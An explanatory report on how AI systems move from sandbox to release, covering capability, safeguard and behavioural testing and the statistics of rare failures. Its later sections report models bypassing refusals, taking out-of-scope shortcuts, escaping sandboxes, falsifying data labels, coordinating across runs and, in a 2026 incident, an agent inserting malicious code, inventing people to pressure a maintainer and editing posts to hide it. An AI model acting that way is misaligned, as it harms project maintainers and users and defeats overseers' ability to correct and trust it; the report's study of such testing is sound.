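# When an AI system should leave its test environment, and who should decide

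## The stages from sandbox to general release

AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta release a new system in stages. They train and test it in a closed environment, then give access to their own staff, then to selected customers, and then to anyone who signs up. Some also publish the model itself, so that others can run it on their own machines. At each stage, more people can use the system or it can reach more of the world, and mistakes become harder to reverse. The company has to decide on incomplete evidence each time, because tests in a closed environment can only suggest what a system will do outside it.

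### What each stage adds

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by training. A computer uses them to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the model plus everything around it, including its standing instructions, the filters that screen requests and answers, and any tools it can operate. The same model can be part of a fairly harmless system or a dangerous one. If it only writes text back to a person, it can do little unless that person acts on the text. Connecting it to an email account creates a different system, even though its parameters are unchanged.

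The sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a developer trains or tests a system without access to outside networks, accounts or people. If the isolation works, only the researchers who run the tests can reach the system, and they can switch it off at any moment. The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's staff use the system, or the developer uses it in its own operations, before or without releasing it to outsiders. Access may grow from one team to the whole company. The developer controls the machines and employs the users, so it can still withdraw the system easily, but outsiders see very little of this stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about their external releases.

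In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected outside organisations or people, whom it knows and can hold to a contract. In a general release, any customer or member of the public can use the model through the developer's service. There may be millions of users, and the developer knows almost none of them. But the developer still controls the computers the model runs on, so it can add a filter, close an account or take the whole service offline.

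A developer cannot withdraw a model after an open-weight release, because it has published the parameters and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone with enough computing power can run and change the model.

Release stages differ in the system's privileges as well as in how many people have access. A privilege is a power over other systems, such as reading files, running code, spending money or using a password. A chatbot open to millions may have almost no privileges, while an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps by operating tools) may serve ten employees and hold all of their passwords. The table gives an invented but ordinary example for each combination of access and privilege.

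| | Little privilege | Much privilege |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | A prototype chatbot that a dozen testers question in a closed trial | A coding agent that ten employees share, which holds their passwords and runs overnight with nobody watching |
| **Many people** | A public chatbot that answers in text and has no tools | An assistant, open to any subscriber, that reads email and pays for purchases |

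The two dimensions bring different dangers. A larger audience makes it more likely that someone in it means harm. More privilege increases the damage when the system errs or oversteps, even if no user means harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a policy of April 2026, draws a similar distinction. The company expects catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological harm to come mostly from hostile use of models that outsiders can reach. It considers loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down a system, about equally likely under any type of deployment, including internal use. Keeping the audience small therefore protects well against misuse but rather poorly against a system that goes wrong by itself.

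### Three questions and two documents

Whoever decides on a release needs separate tests for whether the system can cause serious harm, whether it tends to, and whether its safeguards work. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when testers make it try its best. Meta typically runs these on a version without safeguards to find the upper limit. A behavioural evaluation measures what the system does when it has a choice. Meta runs both because a theoretical ability to contribute to a disaster doesn't, on its own, indicate that a model is likely to do so once people are using it. Testers then attack the safeguards, the measures in or around the model that prevent or limit harm, to see whether they fail.

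A system too weak to do serious damage can pass on the first answer alone. For a strong system, the decision depends on the other two answers, and the stage of release affects those greatly. When Meta tests safeguards for a service it hosts itself, it imagines an attacker who can send requests and try to trick the model into complying. For an open-weight release, it adds an attacker who can change the model's behaviour by training it further. A safeguard that is good enough for a hosted service with millions of customers may therefore be worthless once the weights are online.

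Developers put their answers in two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its strongest models and what it does with the results. Meta has one, which replaced a first version from February 2025. A system card is a report published with a particular model that describes its tests and known risks. Meta calls this a preparedness report. Developers write the framework before they know how the next model will turn out, so outsiders can compare the system card with it. However, Ziosi and colleagues describe the adoption of such documentation as uneven, and find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

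### How the stages came about

The idea of releasing a language model in stages goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs on most subjects, which was new at the time. OpenAI published four versions one at a time, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Text quality tended to improve with size, so OpenAI planned to learn from the smaller models before releasing the larger ones, and to give other researchers and the public time to prepare.

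OpenAI used the nine months to watch online forums, build detectors and share the model with four research institutions. It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse in public forums, and those people showed little technical understanding. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain picked out the most readable news stories written by GPT-2 and asked people to judge them. People rated the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions reached around 75%, statistically similar to real New York Times articles. When the researchers stopped hand-picking stories, they found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million versions, so much of the gain in credibility was already public when the 774-million version came out in August. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the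 largest model with about 95% accuracy, though the accuracy of an earlier, simpler method fell to 76% after the team retrained GPT-2 on product reviews.

This was enough for OpenAI to publish the full model. It is less clear how reassuring it should have been, since forum monitoring catches amateurs, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that criminal groups and states could have been working undetected. OpenAI also did not fully control the delay, because a developer that holds back a model can delay access only until someone else builds the same thing. Students in Munich and at Brown University replicated GPT-2 independently; one decided not to publish, while another group published a similar model.

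Each stage of GPT-2's release made the weights of a larger model public, which could not be undone. Developers now more often keep the model roughly fixed and give more people access to it at each stage.

It matters who gets early access, and in 2019 OpenAI made that choice alone. Its agreement required research partners to submit manuscripts to the company 30 days before sending them to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should pick the early testers instead. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they shared unflattering results.

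Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the GPT-2 report, later drew a fuller map from the releases of 2018 to 2022. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system (DeepMind's language model Gopher);
- gradual or staged release (GPT-2);
- hosted access, through a website or app on the developer's servers (the image generator Midjourney);
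- access through an API, an interface by which other people's software can send requests to the model (GPT-3, GPT-2's successor);
- downloadable, where users get the model but not everything that went into it, such as the training data;
- fully open, with all components public (BLOOM, which over 1,000 researchers built together).

More openness lets more outsiders audit and study a system and keeps power from concentrating in a few rich companies, but it also makes misuse harder to track and safety controls easier to remove. At several levels a developer can also gate access, admitting only some people. Solaiman considers gates fairly enforceable on a hosted service, where the developer can revoke access, but unreliable for downloads, since a user can pass the files on. A gate can also fail while a system is still hosted. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as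 a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, before anyone had decided to end the hosted stage.

The gradient treats staged release as a level, though it is more a route through the other levels. A bigger gap today is that the gradient measures how far a model is exposed to people, but not what the system may do to other systems. This hardly mattered in 2022, when most of these products returned text or pictures.

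*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, turns the same idea into advice for developers. It has four release types: closed development (staff and a few outside testers), research release (a restricted release to demonstrate a technique), restricted API and hosted access, and open access. A developer combines one of these with one of three classes of model, from narrow to frontier, and gets a list of recommended practices. The guidance counts the ability to execute commands or act directly in the real world as one of the signs that a model belongs in the frontier class. This treats privilege as a property of the model, though in practice it is often a setting that somebody chooses. The guidance also recommends that developers repeat the process after a major update, such as one that connects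 the model to live databases.

Meta now uses five types of deployment. Internal deployment is for Meta personnel only. Limited deployment gives a final version to a small set of outside parties that Meta has vetted and trusts. Controlled deployment goes first to a small percentage of ordinary product users. Closed release puts the model into Meta's products for the general public while the weights stay private, and open release publishes the weights. Limited and controlled deployments may involve similar numbers of people, but a controlled deployment is closer to a small general release because its users aren't chosen for trustworthiness. Meta promises a preliminary assessment before a controlled deployment that is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones, and a public preparedness report for each closed or open release of a frontier model. New tools, such as the ability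 to run code, can require a new report if they materially increase what an already released model can do in those areas.

### Who could decide

Four parties might have a say in whether a system moves to the next stage. The developer knows the system best and in most cases decides, using its own procedures. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work or product, decides whether to adopt it. Deployers and individual users decide which permissions to give it. An outside assessor tests the system or examines the developer's evidence. A government can set conditions for any of the other three. People who never use the system can still be harmed by it, but they have a say only to the extent that a government acts for them.

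A party can have a say in whether a system advances by advising, certifying or vetoing. Advice is a finding that the decision-maker may ignore. Certification is an assessor's statement that a system or company meets a set standard, and it constrains the developer only when customers or the law require it. A veto is the power to keep a system from the next stage even if the developer objects. A deployer can veto its own use of a system but not the system's release. An outside assessor normally advises and may certify, but it can veto only if a contract or statute gives it that power.

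In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe options for governments, from mild to strict. The mildest is to encourage voluntary certification. A stricter option is to let a supervisory authority investigate developers, fine those that break mandatory standards and, in bad cases, bar them from the market. The strictest is to require developers to get a licence before they deploy a model widely, much as a drug company must complete testing before it may sell a drug. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought self-regulation was probably insufficient for the most capable models. It also thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that early or poorly designed rules could lock in bad requirements, burden small developers and leave regulators who lack expertise dependent on the industry.

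The usefulness of these powers depends on the stage. A supervisor that acts after release can still do some good with a hosted service, because the developer can withdraw it. With open weights, copies are already out by the time the supervisor imposes a penalty, so only a veto beforehand could have prevented the release. Even a licence for wide deployment may come too late. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that developers often use new models internally and test them on a small scale first. They therefore also consider licences for development, which they compare to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft in the United States needs before its test flights.

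## Testing what a system can do and whether its safeguards hold

In capability evaluations and safeguard tests, it is much easier to show that a model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard can fail, than to rule either out.

### From a feared harm to a test result

A capability evaluation starts with a harm that someone has already identified. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, lists the three most common: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. A short list makes testing manageable, but harms not on it go untested. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools and the software around it.

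Testers then work out which abilities the harm would require. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), divides a chemical or biological attack into steps, from acquiring materials through production to deployment and evading the authorities. A model adds most to the danger when it helps with a step that would otherwise have stopped the attacker. If testers guess that step wrong, they measure the wrong ability.

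Testers can't ask anyone to make a pathogen, so they need a proxy, a harmless task that calls for the same ability. This might be a set of written questions about failed experiments, or real laboratory work with a harmless virus. A proxy can overstate or understate that ability. Written questions leave out manual skill, and OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warned in November 2026 that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) built around images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary lab data. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), the proxy was a simulation, and it was too hard. A model's control scripts for a laboratory robot worked better in a real lab, where they produced three successful DNA assemblies out of three. The researchers suspect that in simulation the model didn't always check its own work, whereas in the lab people kept running the script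 and giving the model the error messages until the script ran.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers switch off refusals, connect tools, improve the prompts and allow plenty of attempts and computing time. If they do too little of this, the model looks weaker than it is. Only seven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included a commitment to full elicitation.

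Ordinary users often fail to get a model to do all it can. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (4.16 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87), but the models often scored higher when they worked alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models by themselves scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Leading experts, who each took portions of the test, averaged 22%. A trial with human users therefore measures the users' skill along with the model's ability, and can understate what a practised user would get out of the model.

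These scores mean little without a baseline, which is what people achieve without the model. The difference between what people achieve with the model and the baseline is called uplift. OpenAI's policy, as it stood in December 2025, set the baseline at the tools available in 2021. If the baseline included last year's AI, each new model would seem to add only a little help, even as the total grew large.

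The last step is to infer from the scores whether the model is dangerous, and errors are most likely when nobody has set the rule for this beforehand. Gupta and colleagues had non-experts write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. The non-experts in biology had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the subject. One group planned with the model, another with only a search engine, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. This design separated help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. A developer whose rule was "expert-level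 instructions" could therefore have reached a different verdict from one whose rule was "material uplift", using the same plans.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested ability rather than safeguards. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received goals, a fully equipped lab, and an inventory that mixed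 the right materials with irrelevant ones, but nobody taught them any methods.

Five tasks together modelled the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling two pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759).

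The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Still, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

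After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI being a slight hindrance or more than doubling the success rate. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* That is a fair reading for these users, tasks and models. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

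The trial is a poor guide to the models of 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and lab notebooks for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND. In the DNA task, participants first had to pick the right fragments from a list, which needs no manual skill. Only 29 people in the AI group used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 41%. The rate was 21% in the original analysis, which counted all 56 people who had requested the right fragments. Many of them had also requested other fragments and then used the wrong ones, so the original count made clumsy lab work look like the main obstacle. The 41% is an upper figure, since those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway.

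The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Only a new trial can show whether better advice would help more beginners finish, and no public laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to exist yet. Even after such a trial, someone would have to estimate what skill in the lab means for risk outside it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, a judgement that the trial itself can't test.

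### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyberattacks are easier to test because the proxy can more closely resemble a real attack. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". To take it over, a model must complete 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeovers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5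 succeeded in 3 of 10.

These networks are easier to attack than most real ones. The model starts with access, no one is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. However, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes), and results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money or time could expect to do better.

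The institute's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the institute did not infer that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. That caution was justified, as the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts the following month.

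### Why developers say they cannot rule a level out

One success shows that a model can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the prompt was poor, a tool broke, the token budget ran out or, as in Cooling Tower, the model got stuck on something else.

A model can also fail a short series of tests by chance. One that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so ten straight failures can't rule out a 25% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 64%.

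Developers used to get around this with tests much easier than causing the harm. If a model couldn't answer an expert's questions about virology, it was unlikely to guide a beginner through making a virus. One of the biology trial's co-authors, writing for the research non-profit METR (2026), notes that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous. High scores don't prove that it is dangerous either, as the trial showed.

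AI developers usually say that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous level of ability, and act as if the model had reached it. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of the documents Google published with its 2026 model of that name, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Google could not rule out in its assessment that the model had reached various thresholds.

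Acting as if the model had reached the level makes sense when the expected harm that safeguards would prevent is greater than their cost. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, H the expected harm if it does and there are no safeguards, r the share of that harm safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. The condition is then p × r × H > C. If H is thousands of deaths, this can hold even when p is quite small.

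Another, practical reason is that finding out can take longer than taking precautions. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran.

However, "cannot rule out" doesn't specify the value of p. A developer could use the same words whether p is 2% or 60%, so a reader comparing two models couldn't tell whether the danger had grown.

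Developers still rule out some capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. The model had scored about the same as an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered reasons to rule out the same ability in that model. An observed weakness is better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a low score is, provided that a competent human partner or better tools couldn't make up for the weakness.

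Anthropic drew the same line for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, after experts used it on two research scenarios with 16 participants each. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders thought that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what higher number would have changed it. His objection seems right to me by the standard of Gupta and colleagues, who want the rule settled before the test.

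### Attacking the safeguards

Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, whether to release it depends on the safeguards. For a model on the developer's own servers, these usually include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and misuse classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. The developer can also monitor and close accounts.

Testers may attack one of these layers or the whole system, and a result for one doesn't necessarily hold for the other. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Of the models compared, it helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. This refusal rate covers only the model's own behavior, and a customer would also face the classifiers. Conversely, a good result for the whole system can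 hide a weak layer. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A capability test of one therefore applies to both, but each needs its own safeguard test.

The attackers can be the developer's staff, outside specialists or other models. They rephrase a request, disguise its purpose or spread it over a long conversation. A method that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Developers also attack the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

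The simplest measure of success is the share of harmful requests on a fixed list that the system handles safely. It takes little effort and allows comparison between models, but an average can hide differences between kinds of harm. In multi-turn conversations, for example, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance. A fixed list also doesn't adapt to the defence, as an attacker would.

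A more demanding test gives skilled people time to search for a jailbreak, ideally one that works on many different requests. The system passes if they find no jailbreak that is severe enough within the agreed effort. Outsiders can interpret a pass only if the developer states how many people searched, for how long and with what access. Experts should also check whether a successful jailbreak produced a correct and useful answer, since a garbled answer does much less harm.

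Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" in Opus 5.5, but as with a failed capability test, a longer search might have succeeded. Google stated that the results of its own testers' attacks on Gemini 4 Argon "satisfied required launch thresholds". Mowshowitz did not find that reassuring, and there seems little reason to be reassured without knowing the thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues write that novices in the computer-based biology study made their large gains "despite existing model safeguards". This doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards failed. The tasks were dual-use, so the same knowledge serves medicine as well as weapons, and a system that refused all of them would be useless to most biologists.

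### Persistent users and false alarms

A safeguard with a low error rate can still give poor protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent probability p of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, a user has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300.

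Real attempts aren't independent. A user learns from each refusal, which makes later attempts more dangerous, but the developer can also learn from the attempts and close the account. If it does so after ten attempts, the chance of a success falls to about 10%, unless the user opens another account. A mediocre classifier with quick account closures may protect better than a stricter one that allows unlimited attempts. The average success rate matters much less once somebody finds a reusable jailbreak, because others can copy it and succeed on the first attempt.

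OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can still stop the attack. This helps less when the layers tend to miss the same attacks. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss only 1% if their errors are unrelated, but could both miss close to 10% if the same disguise works on each.

The developer could catch more attacks by lowering the threshold at which a classifier blocks requests, but this would also block more legitimate users. Dangerous requests are so rare that even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Each day it will block 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

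The harmless requests most likely to look dangerous come from people such as virologists and security engineers, whose work resembles misuse. The biology trial's co-author expects refusals of scientific questions to matter more as AI becomes more useful to science. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. That choice puts part of the burden of uncertainty on legitimate users, and a report on safeguards that covers only the attacks they stopped omits this burden.

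### How quickly results age

Test results can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Users get better at prompting, and it can take outside developers months to build tools that bring out more of a model's ability. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific tools make far fewer errors in the kind of sequence analysis that many of their participants failed. Results from safeguard tests can go out of date too, because attackers keep looking for jailbreaks after testing ends.

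Further training can make a bigger difference. The number of complete takeovers doubled between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which had the same name and were tested about a month apart. A developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one can't assume the result still applies.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The AI Security Institute tracks progress with a set of shorter cyber tasks, and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Even under this cap, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate the length of the tasks they can handle. In February 2026 it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. The institute is now building harder simulations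 with active defences, partly because undefended ones will no longer be enough to tell the strongest models apart.

Thorough studies can't keep up with this pace. The co-author's proposal for METR is to run large trials about twice a year, use them to check the benchmarks, and rely on the benchmarks for releases in between. Developers should also build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers probably take months to develop. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds more risk than expected, so it doesn't suit open-weight releases. A test before an open-weight release would have to account for tools and prompting methods that nobody has invented yet.

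## Testing how a system behaves when it is free to act

A model that can break into a company network may still be fit for release if it only does so when someone with the authority asks it to. Capability tests only measure what a model can do, so testers also need behavioural evaluations, which let the model choose what to do.

A trustworthy system, as the term is used here, stays within what people have authorised. It reports its work truthfully, including any failures. It also accepts correction and doesn't look for a way around a person or safeguard that stops it. These are practical release criteria. When OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Vanguard quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on scope and authorisation and on how it described its work to the user.

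The definition doesn't depend on motive, because a model that misreads its instructions can do the same damage as one that disregards them. Motive does affect the remedy, since clearer instructions may prevent a misreading.

### Where the evidence comes from

Testers can build a simulated task in which the model has a legitimate job but could take a forbidden shortcut. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test. The company took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string of characters, and planted a second string on a server outside the assignment. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this and four other tests.

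| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very hard hacking exercise with a planted shortcut | Attacking the server that holds the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| A second model has just refused a command as unsafe | Retrying the command or bypassing the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or "access denied" message during office work | Looking for another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
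| A message board with improper instructions for agents | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI chose difficult situations and switched off some or all of its usual safeguards, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. It built the refused-command and warning tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained on them. In the office tasks, a written policy on when to ask the user before acting lowered the rates to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI cautions that the zero in the hacking test is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved only two planted services.

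Testers can also search transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, for misconduct in tests meant to measure something else. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body whose network simulations appeared in the previous section, searched the transcripts of its cyber evaluations. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried shortcuts that were out of scope or against the rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some cases.

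After Claude models went out of bounds in four cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Finding those four is a useful check on the method, but it shows only that Claude can recognise incidents like them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought can show whether a model misunderstood a rule or knew it was breaking one, but AISI found it unreliable for detecting shortcuts. Models often wrote nothing about the forbidden step, and some discussed whether it would be cheating and then went ahead. Asking the models afterwards was no better, because they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

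Researchers can also examine the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between reading an input and producing a word. They can train a small classifier on these numbers to detect, for example, whether the model is treating a situation as a test, even when the model's output doesn't mention it. The classifier learns from cases where the researchers already know the answer, so it may fail on unfamiliar ones.

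The most realistic evidence is the system's record in use. Users bring tasks that no tester would think of, and their files and accounts are real. But this evidence comes only after the system has had the chance to do harm.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

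(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. For a service with 10 million sessions a day, that would mean up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the developer can't tell from this test. To lower that limit to one in a million, the developer needs 3 million clean runs, and even then the service could have ten failures a day. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues make the general point in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that moving from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

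A test of Astra by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, shows how easily a small sample can miss a rare failure. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of seeing no false labels. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a small sample was enough to detect the problem. When Apollo added an explanation of the harm inaccurate labels would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on that task, with that explanation, is below about 0.015%.

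Even these bounds are too low if the runs aren't independent, and they rarely are. A set of 3,000 runs may consist of 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks. If whether the model misbehaves largely depends on the task, the tester has closer to 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Agents can also influence one another. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate.

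The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If their monitor catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound doesn't apply to situations that the test didn't include, however many runs there were.

### The British tests of 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

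That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The rate varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs came from AISI's 43 tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and the other came from its 35 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The remaining five models had no such runs in 44 tests combined, but by the 3/n rule their true rate could still be nearly 7%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval suggests.

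Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It had therefore failed to report honestly and accept correction, as well as to stay in scope. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found that no harm resulted, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

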